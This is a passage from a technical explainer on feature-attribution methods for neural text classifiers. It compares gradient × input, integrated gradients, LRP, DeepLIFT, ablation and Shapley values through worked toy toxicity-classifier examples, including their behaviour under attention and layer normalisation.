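The agreement also depends on explaining the logit. If we explain the probability instead, the ablation effect of "thanks" is −0.35, gradient × input gives −0.36, and IG with the baseline of no words gives −0.33. These numbers are close because the logistic curve is fairly straight in this range, but they could be far apart for a comment with a very high or very low logit.

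### Additive models

An additive model lets each feature have a curved effect, as long as that effect doesn't depend on the other features:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

When the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $g_i'(x_i)$, which depends only on $x_i$. IG, ablation and the Shapley value all measure how much $g_i$ changes between the baseline value $x_i'$ and the actual value $x_i$, so they all give $g_i(x_i)-g_i(x_i')$. Gradient × input uses only the derivative at the actual value, so it is generally wrong.

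It can even get the sign wrong. Let the classifier count how often a comment contains "thanks", and let $t$ thanks change the logit by

$$g(t)=-1.75\,t+0.25\,t^2$$

One "thanks" lowers the logit by 1.5, as before, but further ones lower it by less, and from the fifth on they raise it (perhaps because effusive thanks are often sarcastic). For a comment with five, the true contribution is −8.75 + 6.25 = −2.5, which is also the IG score. The slope at $t=5$ is +0.75, so gradient × input gives +3.75. The positive slope correctly indicates that another "thanks" would raise the logit, but the five already there have lowered it.

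A text classifier needs to be additive only across tokens, and the coordinates within a token's embedding can interact freely. Suppose a classifier passes each embedding through its own small network and adds up the results. By the chain rule, the IG scores of a token's coordinates along the straight path sum to the change in the output of that token's network. The summed score is therefore exact for each token, even if the scores of the individual coordinates mean little.

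The same argument, applied to the whole input, proves that IG satisfies completeness in any differentiable model:

$$f(x)-f(x')=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha=\sum_i d_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The terms on the right are the IG scores. Sun and Sundararajan give this proof for every path from baseline to input.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that three common requirements allow only one set of scores for an additive model. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output, so if a function depends only on feature $j$, all other features get zero. Completeness then gives feature $j$ the entire change, $g_j(x_j)-g_j(x_j')$. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of functions to be the sums of their scores, which extends the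 result to all additive models. For a linear model, the score for feature $j$ must be $w_j(x_j-x_j')$.

These requirements make sense only if the score is meant to be a contribution relative to a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call the plain coefficient $w_j$ a natural attribution for a linear model, and show how to recover it in their alternative framework, which drops completeness and sensitivity. They also list an axiom from other researchers that makes a feature's global importance $w_j^2$. For "thanks", the contribution is −1.5 (or −1.2, or +0.3), the coefficient is −1.5 and the squared coefficient is 2.25. Squaring removes the sign, so the squared coefficient can't identify suppressive features.

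### ReLU networks without biases

A ReLU network whose layers add no constants has a useful property. If we multiply the input by a positive number $c$, every weighted sum inside the network grows by the factor $c$, every ReLU stays on or off as it was, and the output also grows by $c$:

$$f(cx)=c\,f(x)$$

Euler's theorem on such functions takes one line. Differentiate both sides with respect to $c$ and set $c=1$:

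$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}=f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so gradient × input satisfies completeness with a baseline of zeros, whose output is 0. It also equals IG with that baseline, because no ReLU switches on or off between the zero vector and the input, so the derivative is constant along IG's path.

Completeness doesn't make the individual scores equal the ablation effects or the Shapley values. Here are the scores for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at (2, 1), where the output is 1:

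| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and IG | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ablation effect | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

We can think of $x_1$ as the strength of an insult and $x_2$ as the amount of politeness, in a unit whose output can't go below 0. Removing the insult lowers the output by only 1, because the output then reaches 0. The gradient at the input doesn't reflect this floor, so it gives the insult the full 2. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. The insult adds 2 if it is added first and 1 if it is added after the politeness. Politeness has an effect of 0 when it is added first, because the output is already at the floor, and −1 when it is added second.

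The ReLU version of the toxicity classifier has two biases, −3.4 outside the ReLU and 1 inside it, so Euler's theorem doesn't apply. Its gradient × input scores for the four words add up to 3.0, although the logit is −0.4. Treating each bias as an extra feature fixes the sum, because multiplying the input and all the biases by $c$ again multiplies the output by $c$. The outer bias then gets −3.4 and the inner one gets 0, so the scores add up to the logit. But an auditor can't tell from a bias's score which word was responsible, and "please" and "thanks" still get 0.

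### When LRP and DeepLIFT give the same scores

Since ε-LRP and DeepLIFT (Rescale) differ from gradient × input only in their slopes at the nonlinearities, comparing those slopes shows when the methods coincide. Ancona and colleagues prove two equivalences, both for networks that don't multiply activations together and with ε small enough to ignore:

- ε-LRP equals gradient × input if ReLUs are the only nonlinearities.
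- ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity outputs 0 when it receives 0, as ReLU and tanh do.

The first holds because ε-LRP uses the ratio $h(z)/z$, which for a ReLU is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, just like the derivative. The second holds because a zero input to a network without biases produces zeros everywhere inside it, so $z'=0$ and $h(z')=0$, and DeepLIFT's slope reduces to $h(z)/z$.

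Together with Euler's theorem, this means that gradient × input, IG, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT all give the same scores in a ReLU network without biases, given a zero baseline. Agreement among the four on such a network is therefore no evidence that they match the ablation effects.

Biases separate the four methods into two pairs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at $x=3$, gradient × input and ε-LRP both give 3, while IG and DeepLIFT both give 2. The output rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 3, so IG and DeepLIFT are right. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence of ε-LRP and gradient × input only for ReLU networks without biases, which is narrower than necessary because the two methods also agree in this example, which has a bias.

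With other nonlinearities, ε-LRP scores can be badly wrong. The logistic function outputs about 0.50 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, whereas the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units, which don't output 0 for an input of 0, and that the scores concentrated on a few features.

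DeepLIFT and IG agree exactly when the network has just one layer of nonlinear units, followed by a weighted sum. As IG moves along its straight line, each unit's input changes at a constant rate. The unit's average slope is therefore its change in output divided by its change in input, which is DeepLIFT's slope. This is why both methods gave "please" and "thanks" −1.2 each in the toy ReLU network.

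When a network has several nonlinear layers, IG averages the product of the slopes along a path through the network, while DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes, so the results can differ. But Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated IG well in most of their experiments, particularly for simple models. Sarpong and Commey also state that DeepLIFT converges to IG as the steps in the input become very small.

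The approximation breaks down when a network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At (3, 2), with a zero baseline, the output is 4. DeepLIFT's replacement slopes give 4 to each feature, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients (IG) gives 8/3 and 4/3, which correctly add up to 4. The same DeepLIFT failure has been observed in recurrent networks, whose gates multiply activations as attention layers do.

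### Products and Owen's formula

The simplest interaction is a product, $x_1x_2$. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, gradient × input and ablation both give each feature a score of 1, because the slope with respect to each feature is 1 and removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two scores add up to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline. IG gives each feature ½, because the slope with respect to one feature equals the value of the other, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path and so averages ½. The Shapley value is also ½, because adding a feature raises the output by 1 only when the other is already present, which is the case in one of the two possible orders.

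The double counting gets worse with more features and larger changes. Sun and Sundararajan imagine a firm that buys goods from abroad. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price per unit from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the firm's spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each input's derivative at the final values by the change in that input gives 18 for the quantity, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, although spending rose by 86. IG and the Shapley value both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

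It is no coincidence that IG and the Shapley value agree here. Both examples are multilinear, meaning that no feature appears with a power above 1 in any term. The game theorist Guillermo Owen found the connection in 1972. Take any classifier, keep each feature $j$ of an input with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, and replace it with its baseline value otherwise. The expected output is

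$$F(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl[\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j)\Bigr]f(x_S)$$

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out this function, which mathematicians call the multilinear extension, and Owen's diagonal formula for the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

To prove it, write $s$ for the number of features in a set $S$ and $D_i(S)$ for the change in the output when feature $i$ joins that set. Differentiating $F$ and setting every probability to $t$ gives

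$$\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}\right|_{p_1=\dots=p_n=t}=\sum_{S:\,i\notin S}D_i(S)\;t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}$$

A standard integral then supplies the weights in the Shapley formula:

$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,dt=\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

Owen's formula is IG applied to $F$, with all the probabilities rising together from 0 to 1. If the classifier is itself multilinear, its outputs along the straight line from baseline to input equal the values of $F$ along the diagonal, so IG on the classifier equals the Shapley value. In the same models, gradient × input equals the ablation effect, because the slope with respect to a feature doesn't depend on that feature's value.

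*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) applies the formula to a case that is easy to translate into toxicity. Suppose that one insult would make a reader call a comment toxic with probability 0.8 and another would do so with probability 0.5, independently. Together the probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The formula gives the first insult

$$0.8\int_0^1(1-0.5\,t)\,dt=0.6$$

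and the second 0.3, which add up to 0.9. Ablation gives 0.4 and 0.1. Those are correct predictions of what deleting each insult would do, but they leave 0.4 of the probability unassigned, because each insult would largely make up for the loss of the other.

Owen's formula is also useful when the classifier isn't multilinear. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes a sampling method based on it.

To estimate a word's Shapley value, an auditor can draw $t$ at random between 0 and 1, keep each of the other words with probability $t$, and record how much the logit changes when the word is added. The average change over many draws approaches the Shapley value. Each draw takes two runs of the classifier and no derivatives, so an auditor can use this method to check IG scores on a comment too long for the exact calculation.

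### IG against the Shapley value

Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and input if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. The "if" half follows from the cases above, because both methods can score the two parts separately and add the results.

The simplest function outside this class is $x_1x_2^2$. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha^2$ at the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ on IG's path, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $2\alpha^2$. Their averages are ⅓ and ⅔. The Shapley value still splits the output equally, since neither feature does anything alone:

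| Method | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Ablation effect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| IG | ½ and ½ | ⅓ and ⅔ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

If the features can only be 0 or 1, like the presence of a word, the two functions are identical, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Integrated gradients (IG) gives them different attributions only because it evaluates them at values between 0 and 1, where a word would be partly present. The equal split is better for explaining which words in a comment mattered, while the unequal split makes more sense for a quantity such as income, which could have been half as large.

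Sun and Sundararajan's condition covers all baselines and inputs at once, and the two methods can still agree on a particular comment by luck or symmetry. That is what happened in the ReLU toy, which isn't multilinear. The term $2.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-[\text{please}]-[\text{thanks}])$ treats the two words alike, and both methods have to distribute the same −2.4 between them, so each word gets −1.2. Now change the term to

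$$2.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-[\text{please}]-3\,[\text{thanks}])$$

The classifier still gives every possible comment the same logit as before, so the Shapley values remain −1.2 each. But the ReLU now switches off a quarter of the way along IG's path, and the IG scores become −0.6 for "please" and −1.8 for "thanks". An auditor would conclude that "thanks" lowers the logit three times as much as "please", although testing the classifier on real comments would reveal no difference between the two words' effects.

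### Taylor expansions

A Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value, slopes and curvatures at one point. It gives a general way to see what each method does with interactions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, expand the model at the input and split the second-order part into each feature's own curvature and its interactions with other features. Write $g_i$ for the slope at the input and $H_{ij}$ for the second derivative with respect to features $i$ and $j$. Applying the four methods to the second-order approximation gives:

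| Method | Score of feature $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $g_id_i$ |
| Ablation effect | $g_id_i-\tfrac12H_{ii}d_i^2$ |
| IG and Shapley value | $g_id_i-\tfrac12H_{ii}d_i^2-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}d_id_j$ |

Gradient × input does not correct for curvature. Ablation corrects for the feature's own curvature, and IG and the Shapley value also subtract half of each of its interactions with other features. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), each feature's slope is 1 and the interaction is 1, so gradient × input and ablation give each feature 1, while IG and the Shapley value give ½. IG and the Shapley value share a row because they agree on additive terms, such as squares, and on multilinear terms, such as products of two features. They can first differ at the third order, where terms like $x_1x_2^2$ appear.

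*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to terms of every order, now expanding at the baseline. It separates the output into independent effects, which involve one feature, and interaction effects, which involve several. Ablation gives each feature the full value of every interaction it is part of. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its features, and IG divides each term in proportion to the features' exponents, which is where ⅓ and ⅔ come from.

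Their example is an image classifier that recognises a study room using the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. When all three objects are present, the output is 5. Ablation gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, for a total of 9. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each. IG gives the same scores as the Shapley value because the function is multilinear.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should assign each independent effect entirely to its own feature, assign interactions only to the features involved, and distribute each interaction completely. IG and the Shapley value both meet these requirements, so the requirements can't be used to decide which is right when the two disagree. Ablation fails the last requirement, but that is a reasonable objection only if the scores are supposed to sum to the total effect. An auditor who wants to know what deleting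 "lamp" would do needs the ablation score of 2.

Deng and colleagues describe gradient × input as keeping only the first-order term, but this is correct only for an expansion at the input. For $x_1x_2$, the first-order term at the zero baseline is 0, whereas gradient × input is 1. They also say that DeepLIFT divides interactions the same way as IG. This is true for a single nonlinear layer but not for deep networks in general, where the two methods can give different scores.

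Taylor expansions also have trouble with ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. At almost every input the second derivatives are 0, and the expansion doesn't capture kinks further away, where the linear pieces meet. Deng and colleagues use networks with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to provide insight into ReLU networks. But they also prove that their interaction effects equal the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that can be computed from the classifier's outputs alone. For two features, it is the output with both, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither.

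In the toy ReLU example, "please" and "thanks" each have an independent effect of −2.4. Their interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 2.4 = +2.4, because either word alone lowers the output to 0 and adding the other doesn't lower it further. Adding half of the interaction to each word's independent effect gives its Shapley value, −2.4 + 1.2 = −1.2. Adding all of it gives the word's ablation effect, −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

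### How far can a nearly linear model be trusted?

If exactness holds for linear models, one might hope that it nearly holds for nearly linear ones. Taimeskhanov and Garreau try to make this precise. They show that, in a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity returns gradient × input plus a remainder. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the size of the remainder is at most

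$$\frac{L\,n\,M}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's largest curvature over its domain, and $L$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. In a linear model $M=0$, so the remainder is zero.

The bound is less general than it looks, because IG has no finite $L$. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac{1}{10}\sin\bigl(100\,(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$$

whose output never leaves the range from −0.1 to 0.1. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG travels along the line $x_1=x_2$, where the slope with respect to $x_1$ is always 10. It therefore gives $x_1$ a score of +10 and $x_2$ a score of −10. These satisfy completeness, since the output doesn't change, but the Shapley value of $x_1$ is only about −0.05. A tiny ripple in the output can thus produce huge IG scores of the wrong sign. The Shapley value doesn't have this weakness, because it is an average of differences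 between actual outputs.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. This doesn't help much in practice, because less smoothing means higher curvature at each kink, so $M$ grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the real one. A trained ReLU network may well be close to linear around a given comment, but the theorem gives an auditor no useful guarantee that it is.

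### Where linear classifiers occur

The linear case is common in text classification. A bag-of-words classifier represents a text by the words it contains, ignoring their order, and often applies logistic regression, whose logit is linear. The scores then equal each input feature's exact contribution to the logit. They equal the exact effect of deleting a word from the text only if the deletion doesn't change the other features.

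Many such classifiers use each word's share of the text, so deleting one word changes the shares of all the others. If we multiply the toy model's four weights by 5 and let each bracket be the word's share, every share in our five-word comment is 0.2, so the logit is still −0.4 and "thanks" still scores −1.5. But if we delete "thanks", the remaining shares rise to 0.25 and the logit rises to 1.625 instead of 1.1. The word's effect, measured by deletion, is therefore −2.025, so the exact score of −1.5 understates the suppression by about a quarter.

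Linear probes are the other common case. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Its input features may be the coordinates of a sentence embedding or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a logistic probe to classify film reviews from 32,768 SAE features of the language model GPT-2 Small. About 1,400 of these features had non-zero weights in the probe.

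For the linear probe's log-odds (its logit), IG, gradient × input and SHAP (a family of methods for computing Shapley values) all reduce to $(x_j-\text{baseline}_j)\,w_j$. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the methods' perfect agreement only to check the code, and trained a second, nonlinear probe to compare the methods.

These scores exactly describe how each feature affects the probe's logit. Raising SAE feature $j$ by one unit in the probe's input changes the logit by $w_j$. But GPT-2 doesn't use the probe to produce its output. If we change the same feature inside GPT-2, the effect depends on how its later layers process the change, and Xie and Al-Moubayed found that the scores agreed poorly with the measured effects.

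Exact scores for the features don't give exact scores for the words either. GPT-2 computes each feature from the whole text so far, through several layers of attention and nonlinear units, so deleting "thanks" from a comment can change many features. To score the word, an auditor would have to differentiate back through all those layers.

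## Why do the scores drift from true contributions in neural classifiers?

BERT-base passes a comment through twelve layers of attention, normalisation and nonlinear units before it produces a logit. None of these operations is linear in the words, and each can make gradient scores differ from the contributions they are supposed to measure. Researchers have proposed fixes for most of these errors, but some fixes explain a simpler network than the one that made the decision.

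### Saturation

A unit is saturated when its output has stopped responding to its input. Take a unit that detects insults and needs only one of them:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

In a comment with both insults, the sum is 2, and lowering it to 1 would not change the output. Gradient × input and ablation therefore give each insult a score of 0, as they did with the politeness discount in the toy classifier, while IG and the Shapley value give each insult ½.

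A moderator who wants to know whether the comment would pass without "idiot" needs the score of 0, while an auditor who wants to know what the classifier reacts to needs the score of ½. Suppose the second word is the name of an ethnic group, which the classifier has wrongly learned to treat as an insult. In every comment that also contains a real insult, gradient × input and ablation would both give the name a score of 0, so an auditor who relied on them would miss the bias.

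The score of ½ can also mislead. In a comment with ten interchangeable insults, IG and the Shapley value give each insult 0.1, although any one of them would be enough to produce the same output. A low score can therefore belong to a weak word or to a strong word with many substitutes. For a pair of words, we can tell which by running the classifier with the first word deleted, with the second deleted, and with both deleted. For the pair whose words each score ½, the outputs would be 1, 1 and 0.

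### Attention makes the scores add up to too much

An attention head lets one word collect information from others. For the reading word $j$, the head outputs a weighted average of the words it looks at:

$$y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{kj}}}$$

The match score $q_{ij}$ measures how relevant word $i$ is to word $j$. The network computes it by multiplying the two words' embeddings together with learned parameters. A softmax then turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Each embedding $x_i$ therefore affects the output both through the content it contributes and through its effect on the attention weights.

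Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what this does to gradient × input. They compared the total score of everything that enters the head with the total score of what leaves it:

$$\text{total in}=\text{total out}+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q,x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance runs over the words that the head looks at, weighted by attention. It is positive when the best-matching words also carry the most content. A useful head looks for exactly such words, so the extra term will rarely be 0. (They state the formula for centred inputs, but the two terms in their derivation are covariances without that assumption.)

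Gradient × input scores add up to the output only if the output grows in proportion to the input, and attention can break that proportion. If we double every embedding, the content doubles, but the match scores quadruple because each is a product of two embeddings. The attention therefore becomes sharper, and the output can more than double.

We can check this on an attention head small enough to compute by hand, in which "you" attends to "idiot" and "go". Each embedding is a single number: 2 for "idiot", 0 for "go" and 1 for "you". The match score is 0.549 times the product of the embedding of "you" and that of the other word, which gives 1.10 for "idiot" and 0 for "go". The attention weights are then ¾ and ¼, and the output, which we take as the logit, is 1.5. Gradient × input gives 1.91 for "idiot" and 0.41 for "you". These add up to 2.32, but the logit is only 1.5 higher than with all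 embeddings at 0.

### Layer normalisation makes them add up to almost nothing

Transformers also rescale their activations in every layer, to keep the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that gradient × input then satisfies

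$$\text{total in}=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\;\times\;\text{total out}$$

Doubling the input barely changes the normalised output, so the derivative in the direction of the input is close to 0. The gradient × input scores sum to exactly this derivative. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=0.00001$, a common setting, normalisation shrinks the sum by a factor of about 100,000.

BERT adds a position embedding and a segment embedding to each word embedding and normalises the sum before the first attention layer. Rescaling the sum barely changes the normalised output, so gradient × input applied to the sum gives every token a score close to 0, however much the word affects the prediction. Applied to the word embedding alone, it gives almost exactly minus the combined score of the position and segment embeddings, because the three scores must add up to nearly 0. Taking the derivatives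 just after the first normalisation avoids this cancellation, but more normalisations follow in every layer.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the model's output for two real models, a film-review classifier and a classifier of handwritten digits. The gradient × input sums were far from the output in both. On the digits, they were nearly anticorrelated with the outputs, so an example with a higher output tended to get scores with a lower sum.

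### Holding the weights constant

They fix this by treating the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and the normalisation factor as constants when computing the derivatives. The head then becomes linear in the words' content, and layer normalisation just subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Since both are linear, gradient × input passes the total on unchanged.

In code, the change is a "detach" command around each of the two quantities, which tells the software not to differentiate through them. This cut the time to explain a film review from 0.017 to 0.012 seconds, because there are fewer derivatives to compute. The sums of the scores came close to the outputs, and Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to biases, which account for a part of the output that belongs to no word. Repairing layer normalisation improved the results of their perturbation tests more than repairing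 attention did.

The nonlinear units between the attention layers need their own rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. The usual remedy is the identity rule, which passes each unit's relevance back unchanged. This is equivalent to using the unit's output divided by its input as the slope, as ε-LRP does. The ratio causes no problems for the units in BERT, which output 0 when their input is 0.

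The repaired scores describe a linearised network that matches the classifier on this comment but generally not on others. They leave out any effect a word has through changing the attention weights. In the small head, "you" now gets 0 because it contributes no content and only affects the attention weights. Yet setting its embedding to 0 would spread the attention evenly and lower the output from 1.5 to 1.

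Treating the attention weights as constants can cause serious errors for suppressive words. Suppose the embeddings have separate coordinates for matching and for content, and we add the word "thanks", with a match score of 1.39 and no content. It takes half of the attention, so the weight on "idiot" drops from ¾ to ⅜ and the output falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Hiding "thanks" from the head would restore the output to 1.5, so the word's true effect is −0.75. Plain gradient × input gives it a score of −0.52. With constant weights its score is 0, which would not show an auditor that "thanks" had reduced the insult's effect on the output.

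### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, try to recover what the constant weights leave out. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the rules. Where the network multiplies attention weights by content, each factor receives half of the relevance. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the match scores. Writing $R$ for relevance and dropping the index of the reading word, we have

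$$R(q_i)=q_i\Bigl(R(p_i)-p_i\sum_k R(p_k)\Bigr)$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation of the softmax. Finally, each match score's relevance splits evenly between the two words that produced it.

In the small head, the output's 1.5 splits into 0.75 for the content of "idiot" and 0.75 for its attention weight. The softmax rule turns the second 0.75 into 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.21, which "idiot" and "you" share. The table compares all the results, rounded to two decimals:

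| Method | "idiot" | "you" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.91 | 0.41 | 2.32 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Ablation effect | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

AttnLRP does give "you" a small score, but its scores leave more than a third of the output unaccounted for. You et al. describe the rules as conserving relevance locally, whereas *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) calls the softmax step non-conservative. The example supports Jantsch et al. In the version with "thanks", AttnLRP gives that word −0.13, which has the right sign but is only about a sixth the size of the true effect.

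You et al. raise two objections of their own, the first of which is to the even split. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, even splits give the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Ablating any one input lowers the output by 24 in both cases. DeepLIFT's scores similarly depended on how the network arranged the computation.

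To test this on a trained model, they removed the softmax from a small attention network for handwritten digits and multiplied its matrices in two different orders. The two versions compute the same function, but their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping. The experiment still shows that the even split is a convention that the function being explained does not require.

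Their second objection is that softmax is hard to linearise. Suppose two words both have a match score of 5, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The slope of the first word's weight with respect to its match score is 0.25. At that slope, lowering the match score from 5 to 0 would lower the weight by 1.25, which is impossible for a weight of 0.5. The real drop is 0.49. Softmax also gives equal weights when every match score is 0, so the weights receive relevance that isn't due to any word.

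You et al. then compared both approaches' scores with ablation effects in BERT. On short film-review sentences, AttnLRP's scores correlated with the ablation effects at 0.22. Treating the attention weights as constant raised the correlation to 0.52, with the largest gains from the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews, this made almost no difference (0.25 and 0.26). In early layers, AttnLRP's rule sometimes did better. The input does affect the output through the attention weights, but a poor estimate of that effect can make the scores less faithful than leaving it out.

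### Newer propagation rules

Most work since AttnLRP has kept one of these two treatments of attention and changed how to apply it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) sorts the rules for vision transformers by the same two treatments. Ali and colleagues' method and DAVE (2026) hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, while AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product behind it.

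One line of work makes the rules easier to apply to new architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works on the graph of elementary operations that the software records during a run, so a programmer doesn't need to write a rule for every kind of layer. The algorithm starts at the output and normally processes an operation once all the relevance from its outputs has arrived. *HiLRP* (2026) breaks the attention mechanisms of vision transformers into four kinds of operation:

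- a linear map
- a multiplication of two activations
- a normalisation or gate
- an aggregation over some pattern of positions

A sequence of steps conserves relevance if each step does. For multiplication, HiLRP treats one factor as a fixed gate, so it again misses the contributions of words like "you" in the small head.

Other papers apply the rules to the inner parts of a language model. *RelP* (2025) uses them to find the circuits, or groups of components, that produce a behaviour, and cites conservation as an advantage because it keeps relevance from being lost or added as it propagates.

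Jantsch and colleagues' method scores both words and components. It propagates the direction that raises the target word's logit backwards through the network, with separate paths for the query (the attending word), the key (the attended word) and the value (the content). It then adds the paths with weights $\mu_Q$, $\mu_K$ and $\mu_V$ that sum to 1. This prevents the double counting in plain gradient × input, but the user has to choose the weights. In the small head, "you" would score $0.41\,\mu_Q$, so an auditor could report anything from 0 to 0.41, and nothing in the classifier determines which figure is right. The method also gives up completeness at the softmax to get a more stable derivative.

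### Points on the path that correspond to no text

Integrated gradients needs no special rule for attention or normalisation, since it satisfies completeness in any differentiable network. Its weakness is that it averages derivatives at points that don't correspond to any text, so the classifier was never trained on them.

To see how much damage this can do, take the original linear toy classifier and add the term

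$$-12\,[\text{idiot}]\,[\text{thanks}]\,(1-[\text{thanks}])$$

Like the rewritten politeness discount, this term leaves the logit of every possible comment unchanged, because it is 0 whenever [thanks] is 0 or 1. The ablation effect and Shapley value of "thanks" stay at −1.5, but along IG's path the term adds 2 to the score of "thanks" and subtracts 2 from the score of "idiot", making them +0.5 and +0.4. The scores still satisfy completeness, so the usual check doesn't detect the problem.

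Gradient × input does worse, giving "thanks" a score of +10.5. It uses only the derivative at the real comment, but that derivative describes how the classifier's output changes as the input moves away from the comment in a direction where there is no text.

The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that trained classifiers contain bumps of this size. Layer normalisation, however, distorts the path in every transformer when the path starts from zero vectors. If a network normalises an embedding with a variance of 1, again with $\epsilon=0.00001$, scaling the embedding up from zero produces 95% of the change in the normalised output within the first 1% of the path. A sum with 50 evenly spaced steps would capture about 3% of the total change. The completeness check does detect this error. Leaving BERT's position embeddings in place along the path reduces the effect, because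 the path then doesn't pass through zero.

Fixes for integrated gradients change the integration path. Discretized integrated gradients does this for text, though without clearly improving the scores. Sarpong and Commey also list paths that adapt to the model, pass through increasingly blurred images, or are produced by a generative model.

A more thorough fix is to avoid interpolation. The sampling method based on Owen's formula estimates Shapley values from comments in which each word is either present or masked, never a blend of the two. But a comment with half its words masked isn't normal text either. You and colleagues acknowledge that their own reference, which hides one token at a time, may also give the model inputs unlike its training data, though removing one word keeps a comment closer to real text than removing ten.

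### What exact scores can't tell

Even if all these problems were solved and an auditor had the exact IG scores or Shapley values, she could still do no better than guess on some questions about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

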